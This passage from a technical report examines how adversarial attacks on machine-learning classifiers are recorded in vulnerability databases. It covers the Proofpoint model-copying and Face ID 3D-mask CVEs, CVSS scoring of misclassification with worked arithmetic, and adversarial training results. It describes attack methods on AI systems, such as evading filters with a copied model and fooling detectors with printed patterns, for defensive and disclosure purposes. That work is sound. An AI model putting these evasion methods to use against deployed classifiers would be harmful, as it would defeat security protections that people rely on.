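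In the record, the flaw has a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. MITRE entered a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. The score therefore covers what the attacker learns about the model but not the harm a malicious email could do after delivery, even though the attacker's goal, according to the description, is to get such emails delivered.

The record also omits the fix. "Through 2019-09-08" could mean that Proofpoint changed the product the next day, or just that nobody had confirmed the flaw after that date. To find out, a customer has to follow the links or ask the company. Removing the scores from the headers would be an obvious defence, but attackers could still use the copies of the model they had already trained until Proofpoint's own model had changed enough to make those copies inaccurate.

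The CVE record links to the ATLAS case study of the same attack, AML.CS0008, in a section for later additions. The case study describes the method more fully. Few CVE records could include such a link, because ATLAS covers only attacks on AI systems.

### Apple's Face ID

Face ID unlocks an iPhone when its classifier recognises the owner's face. In September 2019 Apple acknowledged that a three-dimensional model built to look like the owner might unlock the phone too. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) credits Wish Wu of Ant Financial's Light-Year Security Lab with the discovery and describes the fix only as an improvement to the Face ID machine-learning models.

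Wu had planned to present a way around Face ID at the Black Hat Asia conference earlier that year. According to 9to5Mac's *Cyber researcher cancels Black Hat conference appearance claiming to 'bypass Face ID'* (2019), he withdrew the talk in January at the request of his employer, whose payment service Alipay accepts Face ID. He said he agreed with the decision because the method worked only on the iPhone X and only under certain conditions, and failed on the newer XS and XS Max.

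The cancelled talk probably concerned the flaw that Apple later fixed, but neither Apple nor 9to5Mac makes the connection. Apple lists the fix as available for "iPhone X and later", which neither confirms nor rules out the connection, because the phrase describes the phones that received the new models, and some of those may never have been vulnerable.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Wu's withdrawal from Black Hat Asia became public. |
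| 18 February 2019 | Apple reserved CVE-2019-8760. |
| 19 September 2019 | Apple released iOS 13 with improved models and published its advisory. |
| 18 December 2019 | Apple published the CVE record. |

CNAs can reserve identifiers in batches before they need them, so the February date doesn't prove that Apple knew of the flaw by then. Apple's customers could install the fix and read about it in September, 90 days before the public CVE record appeared in December.

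Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, republishes the full record as *CVE-2019-8760 (GCVE-0-2019-8760)* (2019). The record lists the supplier, the product and the affected versions, which are all those before iOS 13. Apple could be this precise because each iPhone receives the classifier as part of its operating system. In the weakness type field, Apple repeated the sentence about the three-dimensional model, and it gave no severity score.

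NIST filled both gaps with CWE-287, the heading for authentication problems, and a score of 6.8, or medium. The score reflects that an attacker needs physical access to the phone but gains complete control of its data once the phone unlocks. NIST also added the product identifier with the version limit.

Other databases then copied NIST's work. *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), the entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, shows the same weakness type, score and version limit. Without NIST's additions, the Spanish entry would have Apple's description but no score or standard weakness type.

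### What a customer can do with each record

| | Cylance (VU# note) | Proofpoint (CVE and NVD) | Face ID (CVE and NVD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | None | CVE-2019-20634 | CVE-2019-8760 |
| Affected version | A date | "n/a", with a date in the description | Before iOS 13 |
| Weakness type | Described in words | Incorrect comparison | Authentication |
| Fixed version | Automatic update, no number | None given | iOS 13 |
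| Severity | 0, meaning unscored | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Success rate | About 85% or 50% | None given | None given |
| Likely action | Confirm the update and add other protection | Read the advisories or ask Proofpoint | Install iOS 13 |

The Face ID record is the easiest to act on. A company that manages 5,000 iPhones can list those with older software and update them without knowing anything about classifiers. But the record omits how reliably the three-dimensional model worked and whether a better one would fool the new classifier. A bank would need those details to decide whether Face ID is strong enough to approve payments.

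Cylance customers who read CERT/CC's note learned that the update was probably incomplete and that other protection was worth adding. Those who relied only on a scanner that works from CVE IDs received no alert. This was less serious because most customers got the new classifier through an automatic update, whether or not they had heard of the flaw.

The Proofpoint record has a CVE ID, so the flaw appears in CVE-based tools and statistics, but the record's fields don't identify the product or a remedy.

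Vendors can write better entries in the existing formats. Alarm maker A in the previous section could list all software versions before its motion-sensor update as affected and give CWE-1039 as the weakness type. It could explain in the description that the updated alarm no longer depends on the camera alone, but that a printed pattern may still fool the camera. It could also link to the joint warning with the test results. Scanning software would then find the alarms that need the update, and their owners would know what the update does. Company C runs its detector as an online service and has no version number to list, but it could give the date it changed the service.

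### How many CVE records concern attacks on AI

The best available estimate comes from *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented in October 2025 at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. The study sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups. "AI supply chain" covers conventional vulnerabilities in the software used to build or run AI, such as a memory bug in TensorFlow. "Adversarial AI" covers vulnerabilities that involve attacks on the AI itself. "Non-AI" covers everything else.

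There were too many records to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents. One agent proposes an answer and another criticises it, a pattern called actor-critic. The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types that NIST published in 2025.

| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
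| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records describe conventional flaws. Records of adversarial attacks became more common from 2024, but some of the attack types NIST lists remained rare. Maugeri attributes part of the problem to the records and recommends that later studies also use full advisories, related CWE entries and other sources outside the CVE list.

The 0.52% figure covers attacks on AI in general, including prompt injection and the theft of training data, so it doesn't measure forced misclassification alone. Small sorting errors could also distort it. If the system had wrongly placed just 0.5% of the non-AI records in the adversarial group, those errors would account for about 630 of the group's 670 records. The system probably also missed some relevant records, because a short description may not mention that the faulty component is a classifier.

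None of the three cases above would appear in the count, because the Proofpoint and Face ID records date from before 2021 and the Cylance flaw has no CVE ID. A low number of adversarial records is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are rare in products. The number is low partly because people seldom request CVE IDs for these flaws, and because the resulting records may reveal little.

### The databases in late 2026

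NIST can no longer enrich every record. NIST (2026) announced in April that submissions of CVE records had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that month, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

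The growth has continued, partly because AI tools now find software bugs quickly. SC Media (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by 18 September and a forecast of about 96,000 for the whole year. If NIST matched its 2025 output, its highest so far, it would enrich fewer than half of the year's forecast total.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of vulnerabilities: those that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). All other records still appear in the NVD, but with the label "lowest priority" and no scheduled enrichment. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category.

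An iPhone flaw like the one in Face ID would probably still qualify, because federal employees use iPhones, but a flaw in a burglar alarm sold to small shops might not. If the alarm's maker left the weakness type and score blank, as Apple did, those fields could stay blank in the NVD and in every database that copies it. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has supplied one, so a questionable CNA rating is more likely to be the only one customers see. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment or a second score for a record, and NIST will consider the request as its resources allow.

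NIST is also reconsidering the design of the database, and in August it asked the public for ideas on modernising it (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the CVE Program, said in a strategy announced in September 2025 that it would let more outside organisations add information to CVE records. An organisation that specialises in AI could then, in principle, add a weakness type or test results to a classifier's record.

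In September 2026 CISA followed this with a framework for what it calls the program's "Quality Era". It covers the program's governance, participation, technical systems and record content. For record content, CISA proposes to measure the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often CNAs have to correct records after publication.

Whether this helps with classifiers will depend on the criteria. The Proofpoint record, whose version field reads "n/a", would pass a check that the field contains some text but fail a check that a scanner can match the entry to a product. Neither check would show whether "fixed in iOS 13" means that the new model resists attacks in general or only the one Wu reported.

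*CISA's CVE program shake-up* (ITPro, 2026) reports that the framework has no deadlines and that Cian Heasley of the consultancy Acumen Cyber expects little to change in the short term. Experts also complain that CISA has not released baseline figures, without which nobody can tell whether quality is improving, and that the framework does not address the problem of software identifiers (Starks, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026).

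Identifiers are a particular problem for learned components. At the forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to trace a flaw in a shared component to the products that contain it. She recommended package URLs, which are standard addresses for software components that a vendor can include in a product's list of components. They could also work for a person detector that anyone can download, if alarm makers were willing to list the model.

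In December 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became the third organisation at the top level of the CVE Program, alongside CISA and MITRE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. ENISA can recruit and supervise European CNAs and help settle disputes. It can also assign an ID to a flaw reported to it, or to one of the EU's national response teams, if no other CNA covers that flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in an alarm from a small European manufacturer with no CNA of its own therefore has another place to request an ID.

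## Scoring the severity

The three records in the previous section have severity scores of 0, 3.7 and 6.8, and a security team with hundreds of open flaws may use such scores to decide what to repair first. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams. According to INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, version 3.1 specifies that CVSS measures severity and not risk, so nobody should rely on it alone to assess risk. Spring and colleagues observe that many organisations still give the score a lot of weight.

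A classifier is awkward to score because the same wrong label can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

### How CVSS 3.1 computes a score

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* divides the metrics into three groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and produce the score that databases usually show. Temporal metrics adjust that score for things that change, such as whether attack code or a fix exists. Environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's installation. The base score assumes the "reasonable worst case" across all installations of the product.

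An analyst chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and most values stand for a constant:

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 if scope changes) |
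| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness or service the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

A security authority is whatever enforces the rules about access, such as an operating system. The formulas are:

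Loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × Loss, if scope is unchanged

Impact = 7.52 × (Loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Loss − 0.02)¹⁵, if scope is changed

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope is changed. FIRST caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, so 7.41 becomes 7.5. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Scores up to 3.9 are low, up to 6.9 medium, up to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

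The group that maintains CVSS first sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, then adjusted a formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. Constants such as 3.25 and the exponent 15 come from that fitting and have no meaning of their own.

### How gradient descent scores 10.0

Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163, CERT/CC's advisory on gradient descent, and chose the values as follows:

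1. **Attack vector: network.** In some plausible products, an attacker can force the wrong label remotely.
2. **Attack complexity: low.** Attackers can automate the method.
3. **Privileges required: none.** The attacker can submit inputs without logging in.
4. **User interaction: none.** Nobody else has to do anything.
5. **Scope: changed.** A wrong label can alter the behaviour of the car or robot that contains the model.
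6. **Confidentiality: none.** They left this out to see whether the score would still be high.
7. **Integrity: high.** The model's output is no longer trustworthy.
8. **Availability: high.** A Tesla that changes lanes could crash.

The arithmetic is then:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Loss = 1 − 1 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.806

Impact = 7.52 × 0.777 − 3.25 × 0.786¹⁵ = 5.76

Score = 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) = 10.42, which the cap reduces to 10.0.

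Spring and colleagues don't trust the score of 10.0, because a "reasonable" worst case is hard to define for an algorithm with so many uses and the score looks out of line with those of other vulnerabilities. They suspect CVSS is at fault, since people have also complained about how it handles industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. SecurityWeek reports that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems have long complained that the scores can mislead because they ignore factors specific to those fields.

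Another problem is that the calculation combines the easiest attack on one product with the worst harm from another. An attacker may reach an online classifier over a network, but the attack on the Tesla used stickers on a road. If the analyst replaces "network" with "physical" and keeps everything else, the score falls to 7.3. Even "scope: changed" is debatable, because FIRST requires the harm to extend to something governed by a different security authority. If one authority governs both the car's classifier and its steering, the score is 6.1. A scenario assembled from two products also isn't a reasonable worst case, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes as a plausible scenario with high impact, not necessarily the worst one imaginable.

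Scoring trained models one at a time would only partly help. Spring and colleagues expect most of them to score above 9.0 too, because a publicly available person detector can end up in almost as many settings as an algorithm. They warn that so many critical scores would cause friction for the analysts who receive reports.

CERT/CC's own note shows 0 because nobody chose values for the metrics. Its blank form includes "Au", for authentication, a metric from CVSS version 2 that version 3 dropped. A real 0 would require an analyst to decide that the flaw causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. FIRST's scale rates 0.0 as "none", so software that reads only the number could treat an unscored flaw as harmless.

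### The same error in four products

Suppose four products use a classifier to label files as malicious or harmless. In each, an attacker without an account sends in malware over the internet and gets it labelled harmless. No other person has to act. The scores differ because of what happens next:

| Product | Result of the wrong label | Values that differ | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
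| Gateway to a factory | Production machines open the file automatically, and the malware alters their settings and stops them | Complexity low, scope changed, integrity and availability high | 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89), capped | 10.0 |
| Gateway to a document archive | A separate archive imports the file, and the malware falsifies records but the archive keeps running | Complexity low, scope changed, integrity high | 1.08 × (3.99 + 3.89) = 8.51 | 8.6 |
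| Public software library | The malware enters the library's own list of safe programs | Complexity low, scope unchanged, integrity high | 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.48 | 7.5 |
| Weekly statistics on malware | A few figures are wrong, and the attacker first has to discover the operator's private settings | Complexity high, scope unchanged, integrity low | 1.41 + 2.22 = 3.63 | 3.7 |

The first three products could contain exactly the same model. Its publisher therefore can't give it one score that suits all three, while each product's maker can score its own. (Proofpoint's 3.7 comes from the same sum as the last row, with the low loss in confidentiality.)

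Two careful analysts could still score the software library differently. FIRST tells them to score the outcome that follows most directly and predictably from the attack, and on that basis the damage is a false entry in the list of safe programs. But one of them could argue that the predictable outcome is malware running on a visitor's computer, and would then record a changed scope, required user interaction and high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, for a score of 9.6. Both readings are defensible, so whoever publishes the score should say which outcome it describes.

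### What the metrics can't express

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. The closest base metric is attack complexity, which is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An altered file that fools the library's scanner 57% of the time doesn't clearly fit either description. Low complexity gives a score of 7.5 (high severity) and high complexity gives 5.9 (medium severity), so the rating depends on the analyst's choice. The metric also doesn't distinguish a 57% success rate from a 5% one if both count as high complexity.

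Exploit code maturity, a temporal metric, comes closer to measuring reliability. Its top value describes attack code that works in every situation, and "proof of concept" describes code that doesn't. But a "proof of concept" rating multiplies the score by 0.94, which lowers a 7.5 only to 7.1.

The temporal metrics also barely distinguish between kinds of repair. If the library's operator retrains the classifier, an analyst may call the new model an official fix or only a temporary one. An official fix multiplies 7.5 by 0.95 and a temporary fix multiplies it by 0.96, but both give 7.2 after rounding up, so a customer who looks only at the score can't tell a complete repair from a partial one.

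The score also doesn't measure how much effort an attack needs. FIRST says that high complexity means some measurable effort but doesn't specify how much, so an attack that takes seconds of computing can score the same as one that takes weeks. It also tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target well, including its default defences. An attack that needs the model's parameters can therefore get the same score as one that needs only its labels, even though the second may take thousands of queries. The "privileges required" metric doesn't capture these differences either, because it concerns accounts and permissions, and anyone can download a public model without them.

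The attack vector is hard to score when the input is a physical object. FIRST's "physical" value is for an attacker who has to "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable component", but a burglar in a printed shirt never touches the alarm's camera. "Local" describes an attacker who can read, write or run files on the system, and the other two values require a network. With low complexity, unchanged scope and a high loss of integrity, the flaw scores 4.6 if the analyst chooses "physical" and 6.2 if the analyst chooses "local". "Physical" fits better because the burglar must be in the room, but the published score should come with a note about the choice.

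Finally, the harm depends on how someone uses the label. FIRST places threats to life and property, financial loss and the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS. An analyst would therefore score the crash in Spring and colleagues' example only as a loss of availability, just like a web server that stops responding.

The attacker's choice of label can also change the kind of loss. In Microsoft's guidance for sorting reports about AI, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) treat altered inputs as a breach of the integrity of the model's input. Their examples also include an attack that makes an AI moderator ban innocent users whose names match a "banned" word, and one that buries administrators in false alerts. The banned users lose access to a service, so an analyst should record a loss of availability for that attack. Missed malware and false alerts can therefore receive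 different scores, even though both are classification errors.

### Agreement between scorers

In one fairly demanding test, the formula itself came close to matching expert judgement. For *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 combinations of metric values, which account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. The researchers merged the experts' judgements by a voting procedure, then looked for the scores closest to the formula's that were fully consistent with the combined judgements. The formula's scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

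This shows that the formula reflects the opinions of the people who maintain it, but not that those opinions are correct. NIST (2022) acknowledges that no ground truth for CVSS has been available. The experts also started from finished combinations of values, whereas a person scoring a real flaw has to choose the values first, which is the difficult part for a misclassification.

Analysts can differ widely at that stage even over ordinary flaws. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) compares the database's choices with those of Zscaler, a security company, for flaws in the company's own products. For CVE-2023-28799, they disagreed on at least five of the eight metrics. Zscaler thought the attack was complex, required some privileges, and caused high losses of confidentiality and integrity. The NVD's analyst thought it was simple, required no privileges but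 did require a user to take part, and caused low losses of both. If neither saw any loss of availability, Zscaler's score was 8.2 and the NVD's was 6.1.

One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show why analysts should compare their choices metric by metric. Several of these disagreements moved the score in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Had they cancelled completely, the two scores would have matched and hidden the dispute. Classifiers probably make such disputes more likely. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* notes that flaws in probabilistic systems often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify.

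### The software library under other schemes

CVSS 4.0, the current version, handles the dispute over the library better because it replaces the single choice of scope with separate ratings for losses to the vulnerable system and to any "subsequent" systems. In a vehicle's internal network, for example, ESAcademy treats a compromised gateway as the vulnerable system and everything connected to it as the subsequent system. An analyst could likewise record the library's false entry and the damage to visitors' computers separately. Version 4.0 also lets a customer record a danger to people's safety, but it still has no field for a success rate.

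According to FIRST's specification for version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a score based only on base metrics assumes the highest severity for all threat and environmental factors. An attack shown only in a laboratory therefore starts with the same score as one that criminals already use. Customers are supposed to correct this with their own information.

Version 3.1 has environmental metrics too, and its simpler formula makes their effect easy to follow. An organisation can rate its need for integrity as low, medium or high, which multiplies the integrity value by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Suppose one library distributes software for hospital equipment and another distributes hobbyists' games. A loss of integrity could be catastrophic for the hospitals and would do only limited damage to the games library, so the first operator chooses high and the second low:

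Hospital library: 6.42 × (1.5 × 0.56) + 3.89 = 9.28, which rounds up to 9.3

Games library: 6.42 × (0.5 × 0.56) + 3.89 = 5.68, which rounds up to 5.7

Both organisations started from a base score of 7.5, with the same classifier and the same attack. The adjustment is useful only if somebody at each organisation makes it, because a scanner that copies the base score from a database will not adjust it.

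Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a formula. An organisation that runs an affected system answers four questions: whether anyone has published or used an attack, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how badly it could harm people or the organisation's work. Depending on the answers, the organisation should defer the repair, schedule it, do it sooner than scheduled, or act immediately.

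The first three answers would be the same for the hospital and games libraries: a published demonstration, a system open to the internet, and an attack that a program can repeat. Only the last answer would differ, and it could lead to a more urgent instruction for the hospital library. If criminals began to use the attack, the first answer would change and both operators might have to act sooner. SSVC also doesn't use a numerical score, so operators don't have to agree on whether the flaw is a 7.5 or a 5.9.

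Spring and colleagues think SSVC would adapt to machine learning more easily than CVSS. Spring helped design SSVC, but the library example supports the claim, because how a system is used is a direct input to SSVC. CERT/CC's SSVC documentation also includes the *Integrity Requirement* from CVSS, the low, medium and high scale that changed the two libraries' scores above.

Customers will usually have to do the SSVC analysis themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a plan for AI companies that find many vulnerabilities, says few CNAs now supply this analysis with each record, though it recommends doing so where practical.

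OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common web application security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Despite the name, AIVSS is for AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals by taking actions on their own. All ten core risks that OWASP lists concern agents, such as an agent that misuses its tools or has its memory manipulated. *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, also by Huang, described an earlier version as a complement to CVSS that adds metrics for autonomy and for systems of several agents.

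AIVSS is of little use for scoring the library's scanner, because the scanner only attaches labels to files. It would become relevant if a company let an AI agent choose programs from the library and install them. The agent could spread one mislabelled program to a thousand computers before anybody noticed, and OWASP intends AIVSS to capture that kind of amplification.

**Microsoft's classification.** Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI so that its own engineers and outside researchers would have a common way to discuss impact. The scheme covers adversarial examples by name, under "input perturbation", and Microsoft rates them by what the attacker gains:

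| What the attacker can do | Rating | When this would fit the library |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data or use that user's privileges, with no action by the user | Critical | Visitors' computers install new programs automatically |
| The same, but only after the user does something | Important | Visitors choose and install programs themselves |
| Influence the model's output and nothing more | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately | Another check always stops the malware |

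Microsoft's scheme is the clearest of the four for a misclassification, because changing how the product uses the label directly changes the rating. It is also the narrowest, because Microsoft wrote it for its own products and the two serious ratings depend on another user's data or privileges. A burglar who walks past an alarm takes neither, so by the table alone the attack would be a content-related issue, which is plainly wrong for an alarm. Microsoft reserves the right to rate cases the table doesn't cover. It also says it considers how easy an attack is, but doesn't explain how this changes the rating.

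The operator would do best to publish a CVSS score for the library, because databases and scanners are designed to read one, and to use SSVC to decide how quickly to act.

### How to reach a defensible rating

1. **Pick one product and one demonstrated attack.** Take every value from that attack on that product. If the flaw affects several products, score each separately.
2. **List what the product does with the label.** Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* recommends identifying the actions a product could take that would harm customers, online or physically. Those actions determine the losses.
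3. **Count only what the attack adds.** A malware scanner already misses some files, so the loss is whatever an attacker gains beyond those ordinary misses.
4. **Decide the complexity from test results.** If an attack works one time in five and the attacker can retry freely, "low" is reasonable, because success will come after a few attempts. If the first failure sounds an alarm, "high" is the better choice.
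5. **Name the second security authority before recording a changed scope.** If nobody can name one, leave the scope unchanged.
6. **Ask a second analyst to score the flaw independently.** Compare the eight values and settle the differences before looking at the total.
7. **Publish the reasoning.** FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, a short string that lists the chosen values. Add the success rate, the access the attacker needed and the outcome that the score describes.

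For the software library, the published rating might read: "7.5 (CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N). The score covers false entries in the list of safe programs, not damage to visitors' computers. The scanner labelled 62 of 100 altered malware files harmless (95% interval: 52% to 71%), up from 3 before alteration. The attacker needed a copy of the model, which is public." A hospital could adjust this score for its own integrity requirement. A games site could see that the attack needs no account and that any visitor could repeat it using the public model.

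Several common errors move a score far enough to change its rating:

| Error | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining an easy attack on one product with severe harm from another | Up | Road stickers go from 7.3 to 10.0 |
| Counting damage to visitors' computers without saying so | Up | The library goes from 7.5 to 9.6 |
| Calling the complexity high because the attacker needs to understand machine learning, although FIRST excludes the attacker's knowledge and skill | Down | The library goes from 7.5 to 5.9 |
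| Including one operator's extra protection in the base score that everybody sees | Down | A human reviewer reduces the library's loss of integrity to low, and 7.5 becomes 5.3 |
| Leaving the metrics blank on a form that displays a number anyway | Down | VU#425163 shows 0 |

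## Retraining the model and testing the fix

Users of libpng could check its repair by opening one crafted picture. A retrained classifier is harder to check, because retraining shifts thousands or millions of parameters slightly and nobody can say which of those changes removed the flaw. The only evidence of a repair is how the new model behaves under attack, so a vendor can claim a fix only against the attacks it tried.

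In the disclosure example, camera maker B asked for 120 days to retrain a person detector that had missed the wearer of a printed shirt in 18 of 30 walks. B can test the retrained detector against that shirt in an afternoon, but testing it against a newly designed shirt takes a skilled attacker and more time. A fix in the strict sense would require showing that every possible shirt fails, which no amount of testing can do, so a retrained detector that passes these tests counts only as a mitigation.

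### Adding the reported inputs to the training data

The simplest repair is to add the reported inputs to the training data with their correct labels and train the model further. This usually blocks those inputs, which is worth doing because the finder may publish them. It protects much less against inputs nobody has reported. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker can change each value by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, most values can take 17 levels. One photograph therefore has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions within that limit, of which the vendor has seen only a few.

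Learning from one altered picture helps a network with similar ones, but only if the training examples are varied enough. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on pictures altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method. When large alterations were allowed, the networks learned to recognise only that narrow set of alterations. They did poorly on ordinary pictures and had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a many-step attack. When only small alterations were allowed, one-step and many-step attacks found similar pictures, so it was reasonable to train against the one-step attack, which takes less computation.

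Text classifiers have the same problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines a successful repair as one after which an attack works at most 10% of the time and ordinary accuracy stays within 2 points of its starting value. No classifier of any size met both conditions after training on a weak attack called RandomToken. Cylance's 2019 update may have had a similar limit.

### Training against every change within a budget

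Adversarial training keeps producing new altered inputs as the model changes. Its min–max objective, given in the section on causes, is to make the average of the worst losses within the budget as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues' training loop approximates this:

1. Take a small batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Start from a random point within the budget around each picture and attack the current model with projected gradient descent, usually for 7 to 10 steps.
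3. Take one step of gradient descent on the parameters, using the altered pictures and the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The parameters have changed, so old alterations may no longer be the worst ones.

In the 10,000-pixel linear classifier, the unaltered picture scored 4, for a loss of only 0.018. Each parameter's step is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the correct label, which is also about 0.018, so this picture barely changes the parameters in ordinary training. The attack lowers the score to −2.3, which raises the loss to about 2.4 and 1 minus the probability to 0.91, so training on the attacked picture moves the parameters about 50 times as far.

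The network has to be large enough to learn the harder task. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every picture the same label. Their larger network for handwritten digits kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack with a budget of 0.3, while an ordinarily trained one fell to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method alone. Training against attacks lowered their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, known as clean accuracy, by about 8 points from the 95.2% the same network reached after ordinary training.

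### What it buys and costs today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes such figures comparable by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Some use gradients, and some only send queries. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024.

The leading models use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that developers add after adversarial training. It inserts an operation throughout the network that removes small variations of each internal signal around its average, on the theory that attackers can exploit these variations and classification barely depends on them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network on hundreds of millions of mostly synthetic pictures. It ranks just behind the CIFAR-10 leader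 and has the same design, so most of the leader's robustness probably comes from adversarial training.

| Model | Pictures and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
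| Current leader | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Current leader | CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| Current leader | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved substantially, but an attacker with full access to the leading model can still make it mislabel about one in five of the pictures it otherwise gets right. The leading ImageNet model does about as badly when the allowed perturbation is half as large. These figures include any wrong label, so an attacker who needs a specific label will succeed less often.

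The loss of clean accuracy is easy to miss because papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network is without adversarial training. Bunzel compared robust models with the published accuracy of matching ordinary networks. Where the design was exactly the same, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Some of the gap may come from other differences in training, since Bunzel didn't retrain the ordinary networks. With an 8-point loss, a service that labels 10,000 pictures a day would make about 800 more mistakes daily, even if no one attacked it.

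Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how serious each mistake is. With the table's first two models, ordinary training produces fewer mistakes overall unless attackers alter more than about 15% of the pictures. That calculation weighs all mistakes equally, which makes sense for a photo album but not for a burglar alarm, where one missed intruder can matter more than a hundred false alarms.

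Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary step. Faster methods can fail badly against larger perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one such method, FreeAT, reached 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smallest of four perturbation budgets but 0% at the two largest. Training with ten-step projected gradient descent reached 47% at the smallest budget and 22% and 11% at the two largest.

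More training can make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on altered test pictures peaks soon after developers first reduce the size of the training steps, then falls significantly as training continues. A vendor should therefore save the model at intervals and measure each version's accuracy on altered copies of pictures kept out of training, rather than assume the last version is the best.

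### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic data, it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

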